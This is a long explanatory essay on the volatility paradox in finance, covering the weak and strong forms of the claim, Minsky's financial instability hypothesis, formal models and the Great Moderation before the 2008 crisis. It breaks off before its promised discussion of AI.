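# The volatility paradox: low measured risk before financial crises, and what it suggests about calm records in AI

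## What is the volatility paradox?

The volatility paradox is the idea in financial economics that a quiet market is not necessarily safe, and that the quiet may even help to make it dangerous. Most of the interest in the idea came from the financial crisis of 2007–09. Markets had looked unusually safe in the years before it. Economists called this long calm the Great Moderation, and Brunnermeier and Sannikov cite it in *A Macroeconomic Model with a Financial Sector* as a fact that fits their theory. Then structured investment vehicles, companies that banks had set up off their own books to hold long-term debt, began to lose money. As Adrian and Brunnermeier (2011) recount in *CoVaR*, distress spread to ordinary deposit-taking banks and then to investment banks, until it threatened the whole financial system.

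So the usual measures of risk were low shortly before the risk turned out to be enormous. One explanation is that they measured the wrong thing. Another is that the calm itself did some harm by encouraging people to borrow more than they otherwise would have. People use the term "volatility paradox" for both explanations, which causes much confusion.

### Leverage and forced sales

Volatility is how much prices or output vary over a period. Analysts usually measure it as a standard deviation. If an asset's yearly returns have a standard deviation of 10%, the return lands within ten percentage points of its average in roughly two years out of three. Banks often express a portfolio's risk as value-at-risk, or VaR, the loss it should exceed with only a small stated probability over a set period. A one-week VaR of $50 million at 1% means the bank expects to lose more than $50 million in about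 one week out of a hundred. Analysts commonly estimate volatility and VaR from recent prices, so both tend to be low after a quiet stretch.

Neither number measures how much of the money at stake is borrowed. Equity is what the owner would have left after selling the assets and repaying the debts. Leverage is total assets divided by equity. The table compares three investors who each have 100 of equity and whose assets lose 4% of their value.

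| Leverage | Assets | Debt | Loss from a 4% fall | Equity left | Fall that wipes out the equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 400 | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 900 | 40 | 60 | 10% |
| 25 | 2,500 | 2,400 | 100 | 0 | 4% |

The same 4% fall costs the first investor a fifth of their equity and the last investor all of it. The percentage loss of equity equals leverage times the percentage fall in asset prices, so even a very steady asset can ruin an owner who has borrowed enough to buy it.

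Leverage can also force investors to sell after a loss, and this second effect matters more for the system as a whole. After the 4% fall, the investor who started at leverage 5 has lost 20 and holds assets of 480 against debts of 400. Leverage has risen to 6 without any new borrowing. If lenders or internal rules require leverage of 5, the investor must sell 80 of assets and use the proceeds to repay debt. At leverage 25, a fall of only 1% causes a loss of 25, and returning to leverage 25 then takes a sale of 600. In general, the sale equals the loss multiplied by leverage minus one.

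When many owners must sell assets at once to cut their borrowing, the result is a fire sale, a forced sale at low prices. The prices are low partly because the natural buyers tend to work in the same industry and to be short of money at the same time. Brunnermeier and Sannikov, in a 2011 draft of their paper, take this point from the economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny. Low prices then cause losses for everyone else who holds similar assets, including investors who had no part in the original trouble, and some of them must sell too.

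This loop is the reason for distinguishing two sources of risk. Exogenous risk comes from shocks that originate outside the financial system, such as a failed harvest or bad news about a factory's future earnings. Endogenous risk is risk the system itself generates, for example when forced sales push prices down further. Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand trace the term "endogenous risk" to a 2003 paper by Danielsson and Shin, who chose it to emphasize that market turbulence starts with outside shocks but owes much of its eventual size to feedback within the system.

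Brunnermeier and Sannikov express the distinction by writing the volatility of an asset's value as a sum, σ + σ<sup>q</sup>. The exogenous term, σ, reflects news about how much the asset will produce, and the endogenous term, σ<sup>q</sup>, reflects changes in the price that investors will pay for each unit of the asset. In good times hardly anyone has to sell, so σ<sup>q</sup> is close to zero and measured volatility is little more than σ. That measurement does not show how large σ<sup>q</sup> would become if half the market had to cut its borrowing in the same week, because that depends on leverage and on who would be left to buy.

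The worst outcome considered here is a banking crisis, in which banks close, merge, are taken over or need large government support. A steep fall in share prices does not count as a banking crisis unless it has one of these effects on banks.

### A weak claim and a strong one

With these terms in hand, it is possible to separate the two claims that share the name.

The weak form holds that crisis risk does not fall in step with measured risk. If volatility halves, the danger of a crisis need not halve, and may not fall at all. This can be true even if nobody behaves differently in calm times. Adrian and Brunnermeier give two reasons. First, risk typically builds up in the background, as imbalances and bubbles, and becomes fully visible only in a crisis, so measures based on current price movements move with risk but do not forecast it. Second, extreme losses are rare by definition, so an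 estimate of risk will drift down after a run of good outcomes and can rise sharply after a single bad one, even if the true risk did not change.

The strong form holds that a calm period itself makes a later crisis more likely or more severe. It does so by changing how people behave, usually by leading them to borrow more. Hyman Minsky, an American economist, made a similar argument decades before the 2008 crisis. Adrian and Boyarchenko (2012), in *Intermediary Leverage Cycles and Financial Stability*, state that leverage tends to build up when volatility is low, and that higher leverage increases future risk to the system.

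Bookstaber (2011), in *The Volatility Paradox*, shows why raising leverage in a calm market can seem reasonable. If volatility has dropped by a third, he asks, why not take one and a half times the leverage? If an investor's assets have a yearly volatility of 3% and leverage is 10, the volatility of the investor's equity is about 30%. If asset volatility then drops to 2% and the investor raises leverage to 15, equity volatility is still about 30%, so a risk report based on that figure would show no change. But a 6.7% fall in asset prices is now enough to wipe out the investor's equity, where it used to take 10%. The investor is no worse off if the calm is permanent and large falls have become rarer in the same proportion as small ones. If the calm is temporary, the investor will have too much leverage when volatility rises again.

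An invented example shows how the claims differ. Suppose a banking crisis begins in 4 years out of every 100 when volatility is normal, and volatility then halves. If crisis risk fell in proportion, crises would begin in 2 years out of 100. A figure of 3, or an unchanged 4, would be enough to establish the weak form. The claim that calm makes crises more likely requires a figure above 4, and requires the calm to have caused the increase. The claim about severity could be true even if the figure fell to 2, provided that each crisis did more damage because borrowers entered it with thinner equity.

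The two forms therefore call for different evidence. Researchers can largely settle the weak form by taking many countries over many years, sorting the years by volatility, and comparing how often crises followed. A regulator who learns that crises are about as common after quiet years as after turbulent ones should stop treating low volatility as reassurance, whatever the explanation.

Counting how often calm precedes crises is not enough to establish the strong form. Cheap credit, for example, could both steady prices and encourage borrowing. Calm would then come before crises without causing them, and deliberately adding a little volatility would achieve nothing. To support the strong form, a researcher has to show that calm led to more borrowing than there would otherwise have been, and that the extra borrowing made the crisis more likely or worse. A list of famous crises that each followed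 a quiet spell doesn't help, because crises are turbulent and the time before one will nearly always look quiet in comparison. The list also has to include quiet spells that no crisis followed.

Writers often move between the two claims within a single paper. In the September 2011 revision of *CoVaR*, a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Adrian and Brunnermeier (2008) write that systemic risk, the risk to the financial system as a whole, builds up "when contemporaneously measured risk is low". Elsewhere in the same revision they make the causal claim that "low volatility environments breed the build up of systemic risk". Their statistics support the first claim, which is about timing. They used each firm's leverage, size and other characteristics to build a forward-looking measure of how closely its distress goes together with distress across the system, and found that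 this measure tends to be high when its present-day counterpart is low. In their 2014 revision they say outright that the measure does not assign causes.

Other wordings fall in between. In slides on their model, Adrian and Boyarchenko (2014) associate lower current volatility with a higher probability of distress. This goes beyond the weak form because the danger rises as volatility falls, but an association is not necessarily a cause. (The model does include a cause, because the amount that banks may borrow depends on volatility.) In *Tackling the Volatility Paradox*, Kubitza writes that theory predicts that financial fragility builds up when volatility is low, which could be read either way.

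### Where the term comes from

The idea is older than the name, which has been credited to different people. In the August 2009 revision of their *CoVaR* report, Adrian and Brunnermeier observed that risk seems tamed after a string of good news, and warned that rules based on such estimates would be lax in a boom and strict in a crisis. In 2012, Adrian and Boyarchenko called this the volatility paradox "of Adrian and Brunnermeier (2010)", meaning a version of the same report. But in the 2014 revision, Adrian and Brunnermeier say that Brunnermeier and Sannikov coined the term, and they repeat this in the version later published in the *American Economic Review*. Brunnermeier was working with Adrian and Sannikov on separate projects at the same time, so the phrase probably passed from one to the other. It seems fair to credit Brunnermeier and Sannikov, as Adrian and Brunnermeier do.

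The drafts of Brunnermeier and Sannikov's paper fit that account reasonably well. In May 2010 the two economists described the loop of losses and falling prices in their abstract and introduction but did not name the paradox. By 18 February 2011 they had the term in their abstract. Bookstaber used it as a title in December 2011, though he remarked that there was not really a paradox. In his view, unusually low volatility is informative if one reads it as a product of the market's own dynamics and not as a measure of outside danger. The *American Economic Review* published the full model in 2014.

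The two lines of work use "low volatility" in slightly different senses. In *CoVaR* it is volatility as measured at the time, which rises and falls from year to year. In Brunnermeier and Sannikov's model, low risk means a low value of σ, a constant that sets the size of outside shocks. They compare an imaginary economy where shocks are always large with one where shocks are always small, rather than following a single economy from a calm decade into a rough one. Their model can show that people who face smaller shocks choose to borrow more. Readers who cite it to conclude that ten quiet years make the eleventh more dangerous are adding an inference of their own.

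Brunnermeier and Sannikov also changed how they summarized their finding. In their February 2011 abstract, they wrote that low exogenous risk leads "experts", the skilled investors who borrow in the model, to take on higher leverage, "making the system more prone to systemic volatility spikes". This is the strong form, with borrowing as the link, and they kept the wording in an April 2012 version. In their 2014 abstract, they gave the weak form instead, writing that endogenous risk "persists in crisis even for very low levels of exogenous risk", and they now called this persistence the volatility paradox.

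They still make the stronger claim in the introduction to the published 2014 paper, where they say that lower exogenous risk can lead to more extreme spikes in volatility and that low-risk environments favour a greater build-up of systemic risk. Readers can therefore cite the paper in support of either form of the claim. The abstract is the safer guide, because in the model's main worked example the highest level of endogenous risk hardly changes as exogenous risk falls towards zero.

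## How did Minsky think calm produces fragile finance?

Hyman Minsky (1919–1996) followed a single economy over decades, unlike Brunnermeier and Sannikov, and argued that good years change how people borrow. He called this the financial instability hypothesis. People usually summarize it as "stability is destabilizing", which is the strong form of the volatility paradox.

Minsky used "stability" to mean a long stretch in which business is good, borrowers repay and little goes wrong in financial markets, not a low standard deviation. His main example was the United States from 1948 to 1966. *Can “It” Happen Again?* (Minsky, 1982), a collection of his essays, contrasts those years of tranquil progress with the financial turbulence that followed. The "It" in the title is another Great Depression.

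### Hedge, speculative and Ponzi finance

Minsky sorted borrowers by whether the cash they take in covers the cash they have promised to pay out. This is how a banker looks at a business, and *Minsky’s Financial Instability Hypothesis and Modern Economics* (2015) traces it to his doctoral thesis of 1954, where he treated ordinary firms as akin to banks. In a short working paper, Minsky (1992), in *The Financial Instability Hypothesis*, defined three positions:

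- In **hedge finance**, the borrower can pay both the interest and the principal out of its cash flow.
- In **speculative finance**, the borrower can pay the interest but cannot repay the principal when it falls due, so it has to replace old loans with new ones.
- In **Ponzi finance**, the borrower cannot even pay the interest, and has to borrow more or sell something to do so.

Ponzi finance is named after Charles Ponzi, a Boston swindler who paid his early depositors with the money of later ones, but Minsky thought it could be honest. A firm building a large plant that will earn nothing for years may be in the same position.

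A hypothetical firm can pass through all three. It owns a warehouse that earns 100 a year after running costs and taxes. At first it owes 500 at a fixed 6% and repays 50 of the principal each year. After some good years, the owners decide they have been too cautious. They borrow 1,200 in one-year loans, pay off the old debt and keep the rest for themselves. Then interest rates rise to 10%.

| Position | Debt | Interest rate | Interest due | Principal due this year | Cash coming in |
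|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 500 | 6% | 30 | 50 | 100 |
| Speculative | 1,200 | 6% | 72 | 1,200 | 100 |
| Ponzi | 1,200 | 10% | 120 | 1,200 | 100 |

In the hedge position, the firm pays 80 and has 20 left, and a rise in market rates does not affect it. In the speculative position, it covers its interest comfortably but has to find a willing lender every year. Once rates reach 10%, it is 20 short on its interest and borrows the 20, which puts it in Ponzi finance, and the next year it owes interest on 1,220. If this went on for ten years, the firm would owe about 1,519 on the same warehouse. Even at 6%, the firm would be in Ponzi finance if its debt passed 1,667 or its cash flow fell below 72.

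The rise in rates also lowers the warehouse's value. A steady 100 a year forever is worth 100 divided by the interest rate, which is about 1,667 at 6% but only 1,000 at 10%. The owners had equity of 467, and now they owe 200 more than the warehouse is worth, even though the tenants and the rent haven't changed. Minsky called this a present-value reversal. He argued that it can happen to speculative and Ponzi borrowers but not to hedge borrowers, whose cash flow exceeds their payments in every period.

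### The two theorems

From these definitions Minsky drew two theorems, as he called them, though he did not prove either in the paper. The first is that an economy is stable under some financing regimes and unstable under others. Where hedge finance dominates, the economy may well settle after a disturbance. The greater the weight of speculative and Ponzi finance, the more likely the economy is to amplify the disturbance. The second theorem is that over a long period of prosperity, the economy moves from stable regimes to unstable ones.

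Part of the amplification comes from fire sales by borrowers who cannot renew their loans, and the rest comes from falling profits. Minsky used the Polish economist Michał Kalecki's result that total profits equal total investment in a simple economy where workers spend all their wages and owners save all their profits. (With a government, profits equal investment plus the government's deficit.) So when frightened firms stop investing, total profits fall, and even a careful borrower's cash flow may no longer cover its debts.

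The hypothesis is a version of the volatility paradox because of its theorem about prosperity. Without that theorem, an economy could still have stable and unstable regimes, but it might move from one to the other for reasons unrelated to calm.

### How the drift happens

Minsky started from an economy that is doing well but in which people still remember a crisis. Firms and banks after the Second World War had lived through the Depression, so they wanted plenty of cash and little debt. In these conditions nearly everyone repays. Firms that borrow heavily do better than firms that do not, or as Minsky put it in 1977, "it paid to lever". Borrowers and lenders then conclude that their safety margins were larger than necessary.

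During calm periods, lenders and borrowers accept thinner margins of safety. A margin of safety can be an excess of expected income over promised payments, an excess of asset values over debts, or a stock of cash, and all of these can shrink at once. Bankers are normally more sceptical than the businessmen they lend to, but years of repaid loans make them easier to persuade. The new borrowing then makes its own repayment more likely. It pushes up the price of existing assets, which makes it profitable to build new ones. The extra investment raises total profits, so even the riskier loans get repaid, and lenders who check the record find that the looser standards have worked.

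Lenders also help drive this process because they profit from it. Minsky called bankers "merchants of debt" who, like other merchants, look for new products to sell. His examples from the 1960s and 1970s include negotiable certificates of deposit (bank deposits that the holder can sell), commercial paper (short-term debt that companies sell to investors), and real estate investment trusts (funds that invest in property or lend to builders). Some of these trusts paid dividends out of interest they had recorded but not yet received, which Minsky counted as Ponzi finance. Each new instrument makes more credit available, so when a central bank limits one kind of lending, another may grow to replace it.

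Eventually interest rates rise, often because so many borrowers need to refinance, or because the central bank is fighting inflation. Speculative borrowers become Ponzi borrowers, and some have to sell assets. Minsky thought this reversal would be much faster than the build-up, because people can test the limits of debt for years but change their minds about how much is acceptable almost overnight.

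The response to a crisis affects the next cycle. In 1966, 1970 and 1974–75 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, stepped in when a financial crisis threatened, and large government deficits kept profits from collapsing. Minsky thought these rescues had prevented a depression. But they also let risky ways of borrowing survive the crises they had helped to cause. *Minsky Crisis*, a paper from the Levy Economics Institute, where Minsky spent his last years, concludes that cushioning a crash rewards the behaviour behind it, so crises become more frequent and more severe. Minsky also blamed the rescues for the rising inflation of the 1970s, but he wanted to keep them and restrain speculative finance beforehand.

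Minsky's account may not require anyone to act foolishly. According to the Levy Economics Institute's summary of his 1986 book, *Stabilizing an Unstable Economy*, he regarded growing fragility as a natural product of the system, not the result of shocks, irrational exuberance or bad policy. Vercelli (2009), in *Minsky Moments, Russell Chickens, and Gray Swans*, likewise argues that competition is enough, since a firm that keeps wide safety margins in good times earns less than its rivals. Euphoria speeds up the process and makes the crash worse. If competitive pressure would lead sensible people to cut their safety margins anyway, warning them against overconfidence won't help much.

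Minsky's own evidence was mostly the American record. During the quiet years, households and firms took on more debt relative to their income, until the ratios were back at pre-Depression levels. In a 1963 paper, he wrote that the economy was becoming more prone to financial crisis but had not yet gone far enough for a full collapse. The first "credit crunch" came in 1966. That was respectable foresight, but the evidence covers only one country and one long calm, which began with unusually low private debt and ended during the Vietnam War, so it doesn't show how often calm ends this way.

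### Objections

Economists have complained that Minsky never properly stated his theory. Vercelli reports that James Tobin accused him in 1989 of "implicit theorizing", meaning that Minsky didn't spell out his assumptions and that it is hard to tell what follows from them. Vercelli accepts the charge but thinks critics draw the wrong conclusion from it, because Adam Smith's invisible hand was also an informal idea, and economists took almost two centuries to turn it into a rigorous theory. That is a fair reason not to discard Minsky's hypothesis, but it doesn't make the hypothesis more likely to be true, since many informal ideas turn out not to work when someone writes down the equations.

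Vercelli does write some down. He points out that Minsky's three categories leave out borrowers who are already insolvent, and replaces them with two continuous measures. One, k, is a borrower's current payments divided by its current receipts. The other, k*, is the same ratio for the expected future, with all the future periods rolled into one figure. Above 1, k* means insolvency, so the borrower tries to keep it below a safer limit, 1 − μ. In simplified notation the model is:

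growth rate of k = −α [k* − (1 − μ)]

growth rate of k* = β (k − 1)

Here α and β are positive numbers that set the speed of adjustment. While k* is below the safe limit, the borrower lets its payments grow relative to its receipts. Once k passes 1, the borrower is running a deficit, so its debt accumulates and k* rises. When k* passes the limit, the borrower cuts back, but k* keeps rising until k has fallen below 1 again. This cycle repeats endlessly without an outside shock. A shock matters only near the top of the cycle, where a small one can make the borrower insolvent.

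The same model is relevant to another complaint, that the hypothesis does not predict when a crisis will come. Vercelli defines fragility by the size of the smallest shock that would bankrupt a borrower. One can therefore say that an economy has become more fragile without knowing when the shock will arrive, much as an engineer can say that a bridge has weakened without knowing when it will fall. In the 1986 book, Minsky described what ends a boom (present-value reversals, often after interest rates, wages and material prices have risen) but gave no timetable.

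I think this reply only partly succeeds. A theory of fragility does not have to predict dates, but Minsky also held that regulation and rescues can contain the instability. A defender can therefore explain a long calm without a crisis by saying either that the crisis has not come yet or that the authorities prevented it. If both answers are always available, a crisis after a calm is not very strong evidence for the hypothesis either. It is easier to test an earlier step in the hypothesis, which is whether borrowers really do reduce their safety margins in good times.

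### Was 2008 a Minsky crisis?

The crisis of 2007–09 made Minsky famous. Common Dreams' *Why Capitalism Fails* (2009) credited him with seeing that stable periods set the stage for monumental crises. Paul McCulley, a managing director at the investment firm PIMCO, wrote in an endorsement of *Stabilizing an Unstable Economy* that Minsky's scheme of hedge, speculative and Ponzi borrowers had "played out to a T" in the American property and mortgage markets.

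Other economists, including some who were sympathetic to Minsky, denied that his theory fitted the 2007 crisis. Their case is stronger than his new popularity suggests. Minsky's theory is mainly about firms that borrow to invest, while the trouble in 2007 began with subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with weak credit. In *Minsky models*, a survey of attempts to formalize the theory, Nikolaidi and Stockhammer (2017) note that household debt was not at the core of his analysis. Minsky himself wrote in a 1980 essay that ordinary consumer and housing debt "can amplify but it cannot initiate a downturn in income and employment". The sequence doesn't fit either, because a family whose mortgage was affordable only if house prices kept rising was in Ponzi finance from the day it signed, rather than drifting there from hedge finance over many good years.

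But the same essay contains a partial answer. Minsky allowed that households engage in Ponzi finance when they borrow to hold assets in the hope that prices will rise, and he described housing as partly a consumption good and partly an asset. The theorem about prosperity concerns the mix of borrowers across the economy, which can worsen when lenders accept new borrowers on worse terms, even if no existing borrower changes. The banks' structured investment vehicles paid for their long-term holdings with short-term borrowing, which is speculative finance by Minsky's definition.

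So 2008 fits the hypothesis quite well on lending standards and refinancing, but badly on business investment. Neither McCulley's endorsement nor the sequence of events can establish whether the preceding calm loosened the standards.

### What the later models add

Since the 1980s a number of economists have tried to supply the missing mathematics, most of them from the post-Keynesian school, which treats uncertainty and finance as central to how economies behave. In *Finance and economic breakdown* (1995), Steve Keen, one of the best known of these economists, began with Richard Goodwin's 1967 model of the business cycle, in which high employment pushes up wages, higher wages squeeze profits and investment, and employment falls again. Firms in Goodwin's model invest exactly what they earn, but Keen let them borrow. When profits are above 10% of output, his firms invest more than their profits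 and borrow the difference.

The outcome then depends on the interest rate. With Keen's chosen numbers and a base rate below 4.6%, interest payments gradually dampen the booms and the economy settles into steady growth. At 4.6% or above, the cycles shrink at first, but debt keeps growing. The swings later widen until one last boom leaves firms with more interest than they can ever pay, and investment and employment collapse. When Keen added a government that taxes more in booms and spends more in slumps, the economy kept cycling irregularly but did not break down. He concluded that we should not see a tranquil period as anything more than a "lull before the storm".

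The 4.6% depends on the numbers Keen chose and should not be read as a threshold for real economies; he says the model is not meant to match actual time. Nikolaidi and Stockhammer also object that nothing in it brings saving and investment into balance. A more serious gap for the volatility paradox is that Keen's firms follow the same investment rule after fifty good years as after one, so a long calm never makes them more confident. In the model, calm therefore hides growing debt but does not cause it.

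Nikolaidi and Stockhammer sort the literature into eight families, and one of them comes much closer to Minsky's claim. In these models the amount of debt that people consider acceptable rises in good times. Jump, Michell and Stockhammer, for example, let each firm choose between a cautious strategy with a low debt target and a speculative one with a high target. More firms choose the speculative strategy when interest payments are small relative to profits and when output has become less volatile. A stretch of steady growth then makes the economy unstable and sets off a boom, volatility returns, and firms go back to being cautious. This is the strong form written as a set of equations. However, the economists put the response to calm in by assumption, so the model can show only what would follow if firms behaved like that. (Models of learning try to explain why they would.)

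Kapeller and colleagues simulated the effects of government rescues in an economy where poorer households borrow to keep up with richer ones. Stimulus and bank bailouts made each crisis milder but shortened the time between crises, because credit grew faster afterwards. Stricter regulation of bank lending made the crises much less severe. Both results are close to what Minsky expected.

Formalizing the theory has also exposed a problem that was easy to miss in prose. If investment creates profits, as Minsky held, then a boom gives firms the money to invest without borrowing. One firm can raise its debt relative to its capital, but when all firms try to do so at once, the ratio may fall. This "paradox of debt", which Marc Lavoie and Mario Seccareccia raised in 2001, threatens the central step of the hypothesis, that debt ratios rise in good times. Sébastien Charles later showed that the problem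 is less likely to arise if firms pay out much of their profit to shareholders or invest heavily in response to profits. The paradox also applies less to borrowing like that of the warehouse owners, who took on debt without investing in anything new.

There is little empirical research on which of these effects is stronger. Nikolaidi and Stockhammer surveyed the models and found that they share no common framework. Many of the debt models leave out asset prices, and some of the asset-price models include little about debt. Most of the modellers had not tried to estimate their main equations from data or to reproduce the size and timing of real cycles. Nikolaidi and Stockhammer found only a handful of rigorous empirical papers, and these often tested a single mechanism, such as whether debt ratios rise in booms. Statistical tests of whether crises follow calm have mostly come from outside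 this tradition.

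## What was the Great Moderation, and did it help cause the crisis of 2008?

The Great Moderation was a long fall in the volatility of output and inflation in the United States and most other rich countries, from the mid-1980s until at least 2007. The worst financial crisis since the 1930s followed directly, so people often use the period as their main example of the volatility paradox. It fits the weak form of the paradox well, but it is harder to establish that the calm helped cause the crisis, because several other things changed in the same years.

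### How much calmer the economy became

Economists usually measure output as real gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces, adjusted for inflation. *Has the Business Cycle Changed and Why?* (Stock and Watson, 2002) puts the standard deviation of annual US GDP growth at 2.7 percentage points for 1960–83 and 1.6 for 1984–2001. Average growth stayed at roughly 3% a year, but steadier growth meant fewer recessions. If growth follows a bell curve around 3%, output shrinks in about 13 years out of 100 with the earlier standard deviation and in about 3 with the later one. In *The Great Moderation*, a 2004 speech he gave as a governor of the Federal Reserve, Ben Bernanke counted four recessions in the fifteen years before 1984 and only two, both mild, in the twenty years after. The volatility of inflation fell even more than that of output, by about two thirds.

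Two pairs of economists independently dated the drop in the volatility of U.S. growth to the first quarter of 1984. Kim and Nelson (1999), in *Has The U.S. Economy Become More Stable?*, calculated the most probable quarter for the change. McConnell and Perez Quiros (1998; journal version 2000), in *Output Fluctuations in the United States*, predicted each quarter's growth from the quarter before and looked for the date that best separated large prediction errors from small ones. The standard deviation of those errors was about 1.1 percentage points before 1984 and about 0.5 afterwards. McConnell and Perez Quiros traced the drop to the production of durable goods, such as cars and appliances.

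In *The Long and Large Decline in U.S. Output Volatility* (2001), Olivier Blanchard and John Simon described a steady decline over several decades, interrupted by the turbulent 1970s and early 1980s, rather than a sudden break. The distinction matters for finding the cause, because a sudden break would point to some event around 1984. In the published version of their paper, Stock and Watson tested 168 economic series and found that about 40% of them had a break between 1983 and 1985. They thought a break fitted the evidence better than a trend, though their range for the date of the GDP break ran from late 1982 to the third quarter of 1985.

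Not everything became calmer. The ten-year interest rate became about 13% more volatile after 1984. Home building, where the crisis started twenty years later, calmed down more than any other major component of GDP that Stock and Watson examined, and its standard deviation fell by almost half.

The calm before the crisis was shorter in financial markets than in GDP. According to *Does financial market volatility influence the real economy?* (De Backer, 2018), volatility in shares and currencies rose in the late 1990s, during the Asian and Russian financial crises, and stayed fairly high until the boom in internet shares collapsed. It was particularly low only from 2003 to 2007. A bank that sets its borrowing by the volatility of market prices would respond to this shorter calm.

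### Policy, structure or luck

Bernanke's speech is the best-known account of the Great Moderation, though he did not invent the name. He sorted the explanations into three groups. The first was structural change, in which firms managed their inventories better, services replaced some manufacturing, and financial markets became deeper and more sophisticated. The second was better policy, especially by central banks. The third was good luck, meaning that shocks to the economy had become smaller and rarer.

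Bernanke favoured policy as the explanation, and his argument starts from a trade-off. When the price of oil jumps, a central bank can raise interest rates, which restrains inflation but deepens the fall in output, or cut them, which supports output but adds to inflation. A central bank that already manages this as well as possible can make inflation steadier only by letting output vary more. But inflation and output had both become steadier at once, so either central banks had been managing the trade-off badly before, or the economy had become easier to manage.

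In Bernanke's view, policymakers did badly in the late 1960s and the 1970s. They overestimated how low they could keep unemployment, and when inflation rose, they blamed trade unions and oil producers instead of their own decisions. They let inflation build up, then tightened policy sharply, then eased again, which made both output and inflation more volatile.

Stock and Watson gave policy much less credit. They attributed 10–25% of the moderation to better policy, 20–30% to smaller shocks they could identify, such as those to commodity prices, and 40–60% to "other, unknown forms of good luck". They attached many caveats to these percentages. The largest share reflects what they could not explain, which was why the economy had become easier to forecast. Ahmed, Levin and Wilson (2004), in *Recent U.S. Macroeconomic Stability*, also concluded that smaller shocks accounted for much of the fall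 in output volatility.

Bernanke reasonably replied that a shock in these models is any movement the model cannot explain, so an improvement in policy can look like a run of luck. If people trust the central bank to keep inflation low, firms pass less of an oil price rise on to their customers, and the same rise then appears in the model as a smaller shock. But he admitted that economists had not tested several of his proposed mechanisms very rigorously.

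Whether people attributed the calm to luck or policy affected what they expected to happen next. Bernanke said his conclusion made him "optimistic for the future", because he was confident that policymakers would not forget the 1970s. Stock and Watson concluded that the calm "could well be a hiatus before a return to more turbulent economic times", which they called unsettling. A newspaper column from the period, *The roots of stable expansion extend well beyond the Greenspan era*, reported a more optimistic argument by McConnell, Perez Quiros and James Kahn. They credited progress in the private sector, which the column described as more lasting than good policy.

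Stock and Watson's warning turned out to be the better forecast, but it did not describe the volatility paradox. They thought the calm might end because luck runs out, not because people were borrowing more in response to it. Bernanke did not discuss debt or leverage in his speech, and he mentioned financial innovation and deregulation only as possible reasons the economy had become more stable.

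### The years before the crisis

The VIX, an index of the volatility investors expect in US shares over the next 30 days, averaged about 22 in 2003 and about 13 in both 2005 and 2006. In *Taming the Basel Leverage Cycle*, Aymanns, Caccioli and colleagues (2015) plotted it against the leverage of US broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for clients and for themselves. The two lines were nearly mirror images, a pattern that resembles the cycle in their simulations, though they called this evidence anecdotal.

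The figures in the table come from *Financial Markets Regulation* (2009), a report that the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) wrote for Congress. The broker-dealers are Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. The banks are Bank of America, Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase, Wachovia and Wells Fargo.

| Year | Broker-dealers' assets ($ billion) | Broker-dealers' equity ($ billion) | Broker-dealers' leverage | Banks' leverage |
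|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 1,140 | 40 | 28.6 | 14.2 |
| 2003 | 2,027 | 96 | 21.1 | 13.7 |
| 2004 | 2,604 | 109 | 24.0 | 11.7 |
| 2005 | 2,984 | 120 | 24.8 | 12.2 |
| 2006 | 3,654 | 142 | 25.8 | 12.1 |
| 2007 | 4,272 | 140 | 30.5 | 13.4 |

A 4.7% fall in asset prices would have wiped out the broker-dealers' equity at their 2003 leverage, and a 3.3% fall would have done so at their 2007 leverage. The table is weaker evidence that calm led to borrowing than it first appears, although people often cite this rise in leverage as proof. Leverage was almost as high in 1998 as in 2007. In 1998, Russia defaulted on its debt and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed. The biggest jump came in 2007, after the crisis had started, when the firms' assets grew by $618 billion and their equity shrank slightly. Over the calm years from 2003 to 2006, leverage rose by about a fifth and stayed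 below its 1998 level.

The five banks' leverage hardly changed, but their official accounts were misleading because they left out structured investment vehicles and similar companies. Some of these companies' mortgage securities came back to the banks during the crisis.

Households borrowed much more heavily. Slate's *Hock Around the Clock* reports figures from the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis. Household debt rose from 80% of disposable income in 1993 to almost 130% in mid-2006, and mortgages made up more than three quarters of the increase. Total mortgage debt rose from $5.3 trillion in 2001 to $10.5 trillion in 2007. Over about the same period, homeowners took $2 trillion out of their houses by refinancing, while wages were stagnant.

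Investors meanwhile asked for less and less compensation for risk. The credit spread is the extra interest that a risky borrower pays over a safe one. Chernenko, Hanson and Sunderam (2015), in *Who Neglects Risk?*, found that from 2003 to 2007 spreads fell on new securities made from subprime and similar mortgages, even as the quantity on sale more than quadrupled. An increase in supply alone would normally have raised spreads, so the fall suggests that buyers had become keener.

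### Did the calm make people take more risk?

Calm can increase borrowing through the models that banks use to measure risk. Under the rules of the time, banks with large trading businesses used their own VaR models to help decide how much equity to hold against their trading assets. GAO found that these models often relied on recent prices, so a few quiet years could reduce the equity a bank had to hold against an asset. Several large banks later lost billions of dollars on securities that had very low risk according to their models.

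Longer price histories might not have saved the banks. GAO pointed out that VaR is poorly suited to rare, extreme losses whatever period it covers, and that some of the new securities had almost no history to study. Some banks instead used data on ordinary corporate bonds with similar credit ratings. They misjudged what the securities were, which they could also have done in a turbulent decade.

Chernenko and his colleagues found more direct evidence on people by comparing managers of bond mutual funds, whose purchases and past experience they could observe. In 2003, experienced and inexperienced managers both held about 3% of their portfolios in the new mortgage securities. By 2007, the experienced managers held about 4.5% and the inexperienced ones about 8.5%.

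Managers who had been in the job during the turmoil of 1998 bought less than those who had not, and those whose own funds had suffered in it bought even less. Only 31% of the managers working in 2007 had been managing funds in 1998, so a large share of them had never seen a credit market seize up.

All the managers faced the same interest rates, regulations and credit ratings, so these can't easily explain why one manager bought twice as much as another. Chernenko and his colleagues also found little sign that the inexperienced managers had stronger incentives to gamble. Nor does a lack of skill explain the purchases, because managers with good past results bought more of the securities.

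The finding supports the first half of the strong form, that people who have not experienced trouble take more risk, but it has limits. Experienced managers also increased their holdings by half, so inexperience does not explain all of the buying. Inexperienced managers bought more if they lived where house prices had risen fast, so they may have been responding to a boom as well as to a lack of bad news. Mutual funds also borrow very little, so their purchases helped fund mortgages but do not explain Lehman Brothers' leverage of 30.

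### Explanations that do not need the calm

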